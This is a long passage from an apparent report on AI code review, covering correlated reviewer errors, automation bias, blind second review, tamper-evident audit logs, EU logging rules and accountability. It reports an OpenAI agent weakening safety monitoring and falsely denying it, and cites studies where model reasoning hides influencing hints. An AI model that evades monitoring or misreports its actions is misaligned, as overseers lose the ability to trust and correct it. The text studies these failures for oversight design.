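Goldman put his point about the guru and his followers in terms of probability. Once the first reviewer has passed a change, the second one's agreement is evidence only if it is less likely for a defective change than for a sound one. A second clean report multiplies the odds of a defect by

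P(second passes | first passed, defective) / P(second passes | first passed, sound)

The multiplier for a second review is calculated the same way as for a single review, except that it uses the second reviewer's error rates on changes the first one passed. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, it approves all of those changes, good or bad, so its approval leaves the odds unchanged.

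Suppose each reviewer has a miss rate of m, and the correlation between their misses is r, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The share of defects that both miss is

m² + r·m(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 20% of defects, both will miss the same 4% if their misses are independent, but 12% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. An independent second reviewer therefore catches 80% of the defects the first one missed, while a correlated one catches only 40%.

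If 10% of changes are defective and each reviewer has a false alarm rate of 5%, a change that one reviewer passes still has a 2.3% chance of being defective. If two reviewers pass it, the chance falls to 0.5% when their misses are independent and 1.5% when their misses have the correlation of 0.5. In both cases, adding the second reviewer raises the share of sound changes that at least one reviewer flags from 5% to 9.8%, assuming the false alarms are independent.

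Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the version for reviewers with different miss rates:

m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Requiring approval from both reviewers never lets through more defects than the better reviewer would alone, provided neither becomes careless because the other is there. If one reviewer misses 10% of defects and the other 5%, they jointly miss 0.5% when their misses are independent, and at most 5% however much their misses overlap.

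### How similar models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. In one set, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random. In the other set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did highly accurate models from different companies.

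The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the rate at which two reviewers would both miss a defect. Code review also differs from those questions because a reviewer who misses a defect can give only one wrong answer, "clean". Still, the result suggests that different models often go wrong for the same reasons. When Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others, the graders overrated models weaker than themselves, because a grader that shares a mistake marks the wrong answer as right. An AI reviewer could likewise approve a faulty change if it shares the mistake behind it.

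In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade written answers to 8,707 hard questions. All nine gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. The researchers measured similarity by how far two models' answers overlapped beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama 51%. Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes.

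Those models are old, but later work supports the same conclusion. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge how one sentence relates to another. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Applying the same discount as for variants of one seeded defect, the nine judges were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with that correlation could never raise the figure above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, in which case the correlation overstates how much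 the models' mistakes overlap.

Majority votes can even do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 was right. A team that lets a majority overrule a lone objector can therefore discard the only correct verdict. It would do better to have a person check the objection, as long as objections aren't too frequent.

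None of these tasks is code review, but the experiment by Shen and colleagues on wrong Django changes lets us calculate how often two code reviewers miss the same errors. Of the 55 wrong changes, Opus 5.5 at medium effort accepted 26 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 at high effort accepted 28. Independent reviewers with those miss rates would both have accepted about 13, but these two both accepted 21, a joint miss rate of 38%. The correlation between their misses was about 0.57. Haiku rejected about half of the wrong changes overall, but only five of the 26 that Opus accepted.

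A second review by the same model added even less. Opus at high effort rejected only two of the 26 changes it had accepted at medium effort. The two models come from the same developer, so a model from another developer might have done better. The measured correlation may also be too high, because the strict tests may have counted some reasonable approvals as mistakes shared by both models.

### When the same model writes and reviews

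A model that writes a change is a kind of first reviewer, since it has presumably tried to avoid defects. If the same model then reviews the change, it may misunderstand the same things it did while writing.

Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reports on a November survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells a separate AI reviewer and benefits if readers find this worrying.

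GitHub's public records show the same pattern. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 pull requests that were both written and reviewed by AI products. The product that wrote the pull request also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, with some pull requests counted in both groups. Copilot reviewed most of its own pull requests in this set, while other products reviewed nearly all of those from Claude Code and Cursor. These counts are by product rather than by model. Two products may run on the same model, and one product may use several.

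A model's review is less reliable when it takes place in the same conversation as the writing. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code changes and then rate them. In a fresh session, the models rated a working change above a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when they gave the rating in the same response as the change, and to 92% when they gave it in the next turn. Rating in the same conversation inflated the scores mostly for failing changes. In one test, it made a model five times as likely to approve a change that had followed malicious instructions hidden in the code.

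Telling a model that it had written the change made little difference by itself. The bias arose when the change appeared earlier in the conversation as the model's own work. A team can remedy this simply by starting the review in a new session. Tests on changes from other authors won't reveal the problem, since the bias was much weaker or absent on those.

A model may also favour its own code when reviewing it in a fresh session, but the evidence is thin. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), only Claude Haiku clearly preferred its own solutions, and the preference disappeared once the researchers removed differences in style. Shared blind spots are harder to remove. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song looked for them by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and talks written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 64 of the errors, while one by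 Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85.

The mixed pair may have done better only because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that chance could explain. The pair that found 85 errors was also among the luckiest combinations of runs. Song matched findings to errors automatically and didn't check the matches by hand.

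Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, found that the direction of review matters as well. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and each then reviewed both sets without running the code. These are the shares of final programs that passed hidden tests:

| Author | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
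| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts, so a model can find some of its own mistakes. It made Claude's drafts worse, although it was the more independent reviewer. The reviewers rewrote the programs instead of approving or rejecting them, so these figures measure repair and provide little evidence about clean reports. With only a veto, GPT-5.5 couldn't have broken Claude's working programs, though it might have rejected some of them.

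Together, the two experiments suggest that a second reviewer needs at least a fresh session, and that the second model's skill matters at least as much as whether it comes from a different company.

### When a person countersigns

People and models learn differently, so a person ought to share fewer of an AI reviewer's mistakes than another model would. But this helps only if the person judges the work independently. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without checking it properly, can prevent that.

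In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. In the main set of 40, the researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The radiologists chose the correct rating this often:

| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
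| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

Radiologists' experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong, but almost none when it was right. The most experienced radiologists still misrated more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. These figures aren't miss rates, because a rating could be too high or too low, but they show how seeing the first reviewer's verdict makes the second reviewer's errors depend on the first's.

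Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20% of defects. A person working alone would miss 20% of those, but after reading the AI's "no problems found" she misses 60%. The joint miss rate rises from 4% to 12%, the same as for two reviewers who each miss 20% of defects and whose misses have a correlation of 0.5. Showing her the verdict caused the increase, even though she and the AI may miss quite different kinds of defects when they work separately.

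Advice from language models has a similar effect. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with ChatGPT's recommendations available. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 85%. The training evidently didn't fully protect them from the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped.

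Experiments on developers have mostly varied the code's apparent author, not its reviewer. In Singh's experiment with 385 developers, which Rahman and colleagues mention, the AI label had no clear effect, but complexity raised acceptance of wrong revisions. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), each participant reviewed four pieces of code, three of them with planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied whether the author was described as a junior or a principal engineer, and as having used AI or not. The author's rank biased the ratings, but the AI label didn't.

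These results suggest little prejudice for or against AI-written code. They don't show that developers would resist an AI's mistaken approval, because nobody in these experiments saw one. Singh's result on complexity is worrying because people most need help with complex code and are least able to tell when that help is wrong. In the LeadDev survey, 58% of respondents said reviewers of AI-generated code understand its intent but not every detail.

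People also tend to check what an AI reviewer flags rather than what it passes. In the same survey, 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. That saves developers from acting on false alarms, but it doesn't catch defects in the changes the tool passed. Those changes are also dull to check, because the AI has already removed most of the defective ones. Only 2.3% of them would be defective in the earlier example, and people miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare.

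### Hiding the first verdict

In a blind second review, the second reviewer reaches a verdict before seeing the first one. The review system hides the AI's verdict and comments until the human reviewer has recorded her decision and reasons. She can then change her mind, but her original decision stays on file. If she and the AI still disagree, someone else decides.

If people see only changes that the AI has passed, they know its verdict on every one. Mixing in some changes that it flagged solves this and gives the reviewers more defects to find. Where practical, the system should also hide the author's rank, which affects ratings but reveals little about the code.

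Models need the same precautions. An AI reviewer that reads a pull request's whole discussion will see the first reviewer's comments unless the system withholds them. Song describes an earlier pilot in which several copies of a model checked work in sequence. They could see one another's conclusions, and the later copies only confirmed the earlier ones. The pilot was a small, apparently unpublished side experiment in a study of something else, so it is weak evidence, but withholding earlier comments takes almost no effort.

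Hiding the AI's verdict has a drawback, because AI advice is often right. In a 2024 experiment by Emely Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology specialists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice improved their estimates overall, even though wrong advice overturned an initially correct judgement about 7% of the time. Showing the AI's verdict after the person has decided keeps much of this benefit. But the person still has to do a full review, which takes far longer than glancing at a clean report and agreeing. A team that doesn't have time to do this for every change can reserve it for changes where a defect would do serious harm and let the AI's approval stand alone elsewhere, which is more honest than asking a person to sign off without time for a proper review.

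### Using a different method

Two reviewers who check the same code for the same thing can fail together even if they work separately. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with programs that separate developers had written to one specification. Running several versions was meant to let a system survive a fault in any one of them. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that the versions failed together significantly more often than expected if their failures were independent, and that a few kinds of fault caused most of the joint failures. According to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the developers had often read an ambiguous specification in the same way or chosen the same design. Les Hatton later found that several versions could still be worth having, because partial independence is better than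 none.

A second reviewer that is a different kind of AI may still use the same method as the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised models built to make judgements, all scoring work against the same written criteria. Errors were still correlated across the two kinds. Because they also read the same text, anything misleading in the text or the criteria could mislead both.

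Running the program is a more substantial change. A reader has to imagine what happens when a payment arrives twice, while a test can send it twice and count the charges. But tests miss situations nobody thought to try. All 55 of Shen's wrong changes had passed the ordinary tests, so code needs both tests and a reader. If the model that wrote the code also writes the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both, and the tests will then pass even though the code is wrong. Tests are safer when someone writes them from the original request, before seeing the code.

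A formal proof goes further and covers every case. Someone states mathematically what the program must do, and a small, trusted checker verifies each step of the proof that the program does it. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds, so a team can accept one from a model with no track record. But the proof covers only the requirements in the statement. If the statement requires every transfer to balance but omits the requirement that the customer own the account, a program that lets anyone move anyone's money can pass. So the human reviewer has to read the statement, which is usually much shorter than the program. Writing such a statement is practical for an encryption routine or a ledger, but much less so for a web page whose main requirement is that customers find it clear.

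### Choosing the pair

A model's company is a poor guide to whether it will make different mistakes from the first reviewer, although picking a second model from a different company is the simplest rule. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the models.

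Gorbett and colleagues tested the rule with 15 open models from five families, which judged whether statements were true. They trained two kinds of simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the families matched. Results might differ for written verdicts, but the formula explains why lower correlation helps so little. If two reviewers each miss 20%, the same fall in correlation lowers their joint miss rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but choosing a second reviewer who misses only 10% lowers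 the joint rate from 9.8% to 6.3%.

A team can measure joint misses by running its current reviewer and each candidate on its seeded and escaped defects, then counting the defects that both the current reviewer and the candidate miss. Suppose the current reviewer misses 20 of 100 known defects. Candidate A misses 15 of the 100 and catches 8 of those 20, while candidate B misses 30 and catches 13 of them. Although A catches more defects on its own, B is the better second reviewer because adding it leaves 7 defects uncaught, compared with 12 for A.

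The pair can be treated here as one reviewer that passes a change only when both members do, so the earlier rules about sample size apply, and small tests leave wide margins of error. Both reviewers missed the problem in 21 of Shen's 55 cases, which is compatible with a true joint miss rate of about 27% to 51%.

With three or more reviewers, the only safe method is to measure how often the whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail at once. On one set of mathematics problems, all 17 models failed together on 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times the rate that a standard calculation from the correlations predicted.

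Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no known defects. The team asks both reviewers about a statement and its opposite in separate sessions, such as "this change can charge a customer twice" and "this change cannot charge a customer twice". If both reviewers accept both statements, they share at least one error, whichever statement is true. The check gives only a minimum for their shared errors, because it misses any falsehood that both reviewers believe consistently. It can therefore rule out a bad pair, but it can't show that a pair is good.

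The choice of a second reviewer should also account for its false alarms. Under Shen's conditions, about 9% of the changes that Opus passes at medium effort are wrong. Haiku at high effort catches about a fifth of these and costs less than a cent per review, so by the earlier cost rule, adding it would save money whenever a wrong change costs more than about 45 cents. But Haiku also rejected four of the 35 correct changes. If each false alarm takes $20 of a developer's time to resolve, the threshold rises to about $120. Nearly all the cost of adding Haiku is then developer time spent on false alarms, so a model's low price makes it a good second reviewer only if its objections are usually worth reading.

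## Keeping an audit trail

A change that two reviewers have passed can still turn out to be faulty, sometimes months later. The team will then want to know what each reviewer looked at, and whether other changes they passed have the same fault. The team can find out from an audit trail, a record made at the time from which an outsider can reconstruct which reviewer examined what and why the change went through.

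The audit trail also supplies the data for a track record. Re-reviewing a sample of approvals, comparing two versions and counting joint misses all require knowing which configuration gave which verdict on which change.

An audit trail can show that a procedure ran, but not that the verdict was right. A reviewer that opens every relevant file, runs the tests and misunderstands the results leaves as complete a trail as one that gets the answer right.

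### What to record

| Field | Contents | Why the team needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Material reviewed | The exact change, with a hash | To confirm that the code that went live is the code that passed |
| Configuration | Model version, instructions, tools and settings | To find other verdicts from the same reviewer |
| Context supplied | The author's description, linked documents, earlier comments | To see what could have informed or misled the reviewer |
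| Work done | Files opened, tests run and their output | To see whether the reviewer ever looked at the faulty part |
| Verdict | Clean, defective or undetermined, with comments and stated confidence | To calculate error rates and see whether low confidence predicts errors |
| Human overrides | Who overruled the reviewer, when and why | To study the disagreements |
| Later outcome | Reverts, incidents and the results of sampled re-reviews | To compare the verdict with what happened |

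A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the hash. If the hash of a change at merging differs from the one recorded with its approval, someone edited the change after the review. Nobody can rebuild the file from its hash, so the team also has to keep the reviewed version, which some teams delete after merging.

The record of the reviewer's work helps the team decide how to prevent similar misses. Suppose a change breaks a billing program in another folder. If the reviewer never opened that folder, wider access or a better search tool might prevent the next miss. If it read the billing program and still approved the change, more context probably won't help.

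An empty outcome field means only that nobody has found a defect yet. The log needs a separate entry for "re-reviewed, no defect found", or the team will count approvals nobody rechecked as correct ones.

### Reopening past approvals

Suppose a shop charges some customers twice. The cause is a change that retries a failed payment without checking whether the first attempt went through, and version X of the AI reviewer had passed it. The team replays the review twenty times, and version X misses the fault in eighteen of them. It then tries a few other changes with the same fault and gets similar results, so this looks like a blind spot. The team can retrieve every approval it may need to reopen with one query:

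```sql
SELECT change_id, material_hash, config_id, approved_at
FROM   reviews
WHERE  model_version = 'X'
  AND  verdict = 'clean'
  AND  merged = TRUE
ORDER  BY approved_at;
```

The query searches the log for every change that version X passed as clean and the team then merged. It includes changes that a person also approved, because people who have seen a clean report may miss the same fault.

Suppose a search of the log returns 9,000 changes. The log has no field for payment retries because nobody could have known they would matter, but the team can narrow the list to 400 by searching the stored changes for code that calls the payment service. The team then runs those 400 through a newer configuration of the reviewer, which catches 95% of seeded examples of this fault. It flags 12, and people confirm that seven are real. At that catch rate, the team should expect about 0.4 faulty changes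 to remain undetected among the 400.

The search could have missed some payment code, for instance where a developer gave the service another name. Checking a random 300 of the other 8,600 changes and finding none with the fault would put the share that have it below about 1%, which could still be as many as 86 changes. Improving the search is therefore a better use of time than enlarging the sample.

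Without the model version in the log, the team would have to start from every approval it had ever accepted from the product.

Rewind, the backup company, can retrieve all of a quarter's AI approvals with a single query, according to North. Its system also connects to the company's incident reports, so when a report refers to a pull request, the dashboard shows whether the AI approved it and displays the original verdict. This helps explain faults that have already caused trouble. A search by version can also find faults before they cause any.

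### The experienced auditor test

Financial auditors have a standard for how much to write down. It is *AS 1215*, set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. A revised version takes effect on 15 December 2026. Under the standard, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job must be able to understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions from the file, and tell who did the work, who reviewed it and when. "Experienced" means someone who understands auditing and has studied the company's industry, so the file needn't explain the basics of accounting.

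For an AI review, the equivalent reader is a senior engineer from another team who knows the programming language and the kind of system. She should be able to work out from the log alone what the AI examined and what it concluded. "Approved by Copilot, 14:02" is not enough for that. A list of the files the AI opened and the tests it ran, along with the configuration and the exact change, is almost enough.

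Under the standard, auditors must identify the items they inspected, but can do this by giving the selection rule, such as every 40th invoice starting from number 452. An AI reviewer's log could likewise record "all files that call this function", as long as someone can still run that search on the same version of the code.

Auditors must also keep information that contradicts their final conclusion, including disagreements within the team. An AI reviewer's log should therefore include every run. If an author requests five reviews and merges the change after the only clean one, a log of only the last verdict would omit four objections. When a product combines several specialised reviewers, the log should also include any concern that the final verdict overrides.

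The auditor must complete the audit file within 14 days of the report's release and then keep it for seven years. After the 14 days, nobody may delete anything from it, and any addition needs a date, a name and a reason. A software team can likewise add later reverts or incidents to its log and leave the original verdict unchanged.

If someone later doubts that the auditors did the work, their oral explanation isn't enough by itself. Asking a model afterwards why it approved a change is the closest equivalent in AI review. Its answer deserves even less weight than an auditor's, because the model has no memory of the review and can only produce a plausible account from whatever the team shows it.

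### Whether the model's reasoning counts as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a reviewer writes that a function checks who owns the account, that the tests pass, and that the change is therefore safe. An outsider can check the first claim against the code and the second against the test log, but she can't tell from the text whether those reasons produced the verdict.

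In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often such reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer. They put hints into multiple-choice questions. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In code review, a similar hint might be a line in the author's description saying that a senior engineer has already checked the change. The reviewer could approve the change because of that line and write only about the code.

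A model's written reasoning seems to be more informative on harder problems. Also in 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models struggled to hide what they were doing on tasks too difficult to complete without writing out the steps. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Siddharth Boppana and colleagues read two models' likely answers from their internal activity while they reasoned. On easy recall questions, the models had often settled on an answer long before the text showed it. On difficult science questions, the answer developed along with the text. None of these studies involved code review, but they suggest that a reviewer's explanations may be least informative for routine changes, the ones teams most want AI to approve.

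Some products make part of the explanation checkable. Vercel has its model quote lines from the change before it gives a risk level, and a program could confirm that the quotes are accurate. Accurate quotes don't prove that those lines determined the risk level. The model also defaults to "low risk" when it finds no evidence of risk, so a low-risk label can mean that the change is harmless or that the model overlooked something.

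Rewind separates judgement from decision by having AI reviewers produce findings and a short conventional program apply fixed rules to them. Anyone can then trace how a set of findings led to an approval. But if the AI found nothing, the trace shows only that there were no findings, because the reason is still inside the model.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping as a source of leads. In the Django experiment by Shen and colleagues, many of the mistaken approvals described the defect that made the change wrong. A team that discovers a new fault can search old reviews for similar descriptions and check those changes first. The team can't rely heavily on such searches, partly because some developers release only a summary of a model's reasoning.

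### Who writes the log

The reviewer shouldn't write its own audit trail. If a model reports that it ran the tests, the team needs a record from the system that would have run them. It is simplest if the software that passes requests to the model and carries out its commands also logs everything as it happens, because the model then doesn't need write access to the log.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. A separate log can help expose false denials, but it is more often needed to catch ordinary mistakes, since a model may confuse a test it planned to run with one it ran.

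A chain of hashes makes later tampering visible. Each new entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

h<sub>i</sub> = H(entry<sub>i</sub>, h<sub>i−1</sub>)

If someone alters a log entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate the hash chain, so the team should regularly copy the latest hash to a system that person can't change. The chain can't reveal reviews that nobody logged, so the team can also require a matching log entry before any AI approval counts towards merging.

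### European rules and draft standards

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

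Article 19, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws set a different rule. The European Commission's *Article 26* has a similar rule for deployers, the organisations that use the system, and also requires them to monitor how it operates.

None of these duties applies yet. They were originally due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

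| Type of high-risk system | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

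An ordinary code reviewer isn't on the high-risk list, so most software teams would keep these logs by choice. It could become high-risk if an employer used it to evaluate engineers' performance, because Annex III includes that use. An AI that reads mammograms would normally be covered as a medical device.

Six months is too short for many reviews. The Swedish screening trial counted cancers that appeared up to two years after a clean result, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six months couldn't investigate most of them. The Act also requires a period suited to the system's purpose, and a draft European standard, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), is more specific. For harm that can't be reversed, it requires providers to keep logs until people could identify the harm and trace its cause.

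That draft builds on ISO/IEC 24970, a planned international standard for AI logging. CEN's draft of that standard, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), covers what should trigger a log entry, what the entry should include and who may read it. Triggers include software errors, unusual inputs, signs that the model's behaviour is drifting and human interventions. Under this draft, the logging component can be part of the AI system or linked to it, so the separation described above isn't required by definition. The draft also warns that developers can't fully know what is worth logging until the system is running, as the payment example shows.

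Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (June 2026) that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, while the European standard was still open for comments. CEN's catalogue lists mid-2027 as the publication date for both European texts. In the meantime, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers a non-binding guide to record-keeping.

A retention policy doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the logs. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* notes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover the relevant AI systems or that someone knows how to retrieve the records. A team can test whether its records are retrievable by asking an engineer from another team to reconstruct a year-old approval.

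### What claims about SOC 2 establish

Service companies often have to show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses the company's controls over areas such as security. These controls include how the company approves software changes, so a company that lets AI approve changes needs its auditor to accept the arrangement.

Intercom says it worked with its auditor, Schellman, before expanding AI approval, to confirm that the process and its evidence met SOC 2 and several other frameworks. It records the review comments, the decision, the test results and the merge for every AI approval. Vercel says it remained compliant throughout its trial and involved its head of governance, risk and compliance. Vercel argues that these frameworks require a consistent, documented process for changes but don't specifically require a person to review them.

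Vercel's reading seems right. The SOC 2 criterion on changes calls for companies to authorise, document, test and approve them, but it doesn't require a person to read the code. These accounts are reasonable evidence that AI approval is compatible with SOC 2. Intercom's is stronger because it names an outside auditor, but neither company's post includes an auditor's report on the process, and another auditor might ask for more.

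Even a published report would reveal little about how many defects the AI reviewer misses. The auditor checks whether the company's controls are suitable and, in the more demanding type of report, whether they worked as described over a period. If the control is "an AI reviews every change and the system records its verdict", a company could meet it with a reviewer that misses most defects.

Vercel also says that 52% of its earlier human approvals had no documentation, whereas every change now has a written risk assessment. This improves the record, because an outside engineer could read "CSS-only theme changes", look at the quoted line and confirm the classification. But the model doesn't search thoroughly for defects, so the assessment can't document such a search. Intercom's published list of records doesn't mention the model version or the files the AI opened, so it isn't clear whether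 the company could find every approval affected by a blind spot.

Rewind adds a rule separating writing code from releasing it. North says that when an agent writes a change, the AI may review it, but a person has to click the merge button. The click shows that someone authorised the change, though not that they read it. Similarly, the PCAOB says that initials beside a completed step on an auditor's checklist still need supporting documents.

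### Storage and privacy

Storage is cheap compared with the review itself. If each log entry takes up one megabyte and a cloud provider charges two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping an entry for seven years costs less than a fifth of a cent, while Rewind's AI reviews cost an average of 73 cents each. The team can save space by storing each configuration once and putting only its identifier in each entry. Building the log and keeping it searchable will usually cost more than the storage.

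Privacy is a harder problem. Test output may contain customers' details, and a change may include a password added by mistake. A log of everything the reviewer saw also puts in one place material that an attacker would otherwise have to collect from many systems. Logging less, or limiting who can read the log, makes faults harder to trace, as Anthropic found in 2025.

A team can reduce the conflict by keeping different fields for different lengths of time. Hashes, configurations, verdicts and outcomes take little space and contain little personal information, so the team can keep them for years. It can remove passwords and customer data from the full context before storing it, restrict who may read what remains, and delete that sooner. If the team encrypts each review's context with a separate key, it can make the context unreadable by destroying the key. This doesn't break the chain of hashes,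 as long as the chain was calculated from the encrypted version.

The log of human overrides needs particular care because it contains names. If managers use it to rank engineers by how often they disagree with the AI, some engineers will stop disagreeing, and the team will lose some of its best evidence of the AI's mistakes.

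## Deciding who answers for a wrong clean report

If an AI reviewer's clean report misses a costly fault, someone else has to bear the loss because the AI can't. The organisation therefore has to decide beforehand whether a person, the vendor or an insurer will answer for the AI's reports. Whoever expects to pay for missed defects has a reason to prevent them, but that helps only if they can.

### What colleagues owe each other

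According to GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI*, pull requests built accountability into software because nobody could merge one without another developer's approval. The engineers Alami, Jensen and Ernst interviewed for *Accountability in Code Review* (2025) cared about code quality because of their own standards, professional integrity, pride and reputation. They mostly talked about their responsibility for code they had written themselves.

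Alami and his co-authors then ran four group sessions in which five or six engineers reviewed code together. In these sessions, the participants began to say "we". One said that once he approves a change, "I'm also on the line at that point, not just the author".

In the second hour of each session, the groups discussed a review by ChatGPT. One engineer said he would now be the only person responsible, because nobody can hold a model accountable. Another said there was "no reputation in the game". Yet several engineers thought the review was good, and one said it had raised security problems he might not have considered. Some also complained that ChatGPT couldn't see the rest of the code. That complaint dates from early 2024 and no longer applies to most products, but there is still no second person responsible for the review.

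Alami (2025), in *Engagement in Code Review*, describes the result as a move from social obligation to moral responsibility, in which engineers answer to their own standards instead of their peers. That may be enough when an engineer is conscientious and not busy. Both studies show that people feel less shared responsibility with an AI reviewer, but neither measured defects, so they don't show that the code gets worse.

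When an AI's approval replaces a colleague's, only one person has something at stake instead of two. If an agent also wrote the change, there may be nobody unless the team names an owner. Developers seem to want an owner. In the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), practitioners were more willing to review an AI-written change if somebody would clearly own it after merging.

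### The person who ships the change

The engineer who ships a change is the obvious person to answer for a wrong clean report, and Intercom has made this a rule. Engineers there have to watch their changes go live and be ready to roll them back, even if only the AI approved them. They can also ask for a human review of any change. The rule is clear, easy to follow, and gives the job to someone who knows what the change was supposed to do. Code at Intercom goes live an average of 12 minutes after merging, so the engineer will probably still remember the details if something breaks.

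The objection is that she may be blamed for a failure she could hardly have prevented. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples to protect the passengers. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident and had kept the reactor running. Newspapers still blamed "human error", meaning the operators.

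Elish relies on a few famous accidents and the news coverage of them, so she can't show how often this happens, and the operators did make mistakes. Still, an engineer who reads "no problems found" on a 600-line change is in a position similar to theirs, because the message looks the same whether the reviewer examined the dangerous part or never opened the file.

The objection is weaker if the organisation specifies what the engineer answers for. Watching a release and rolling it back quickly reduces the loss from a defect, and she controls both. She doesn't control the reviewer's miss rate, because other people choose the model and write its instructions. The organisation can reasonably criticise her for ignoring an alarm for three hours, but not for a defect that the AI missed and she had no particular reason to suspect.

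### The professional who signs

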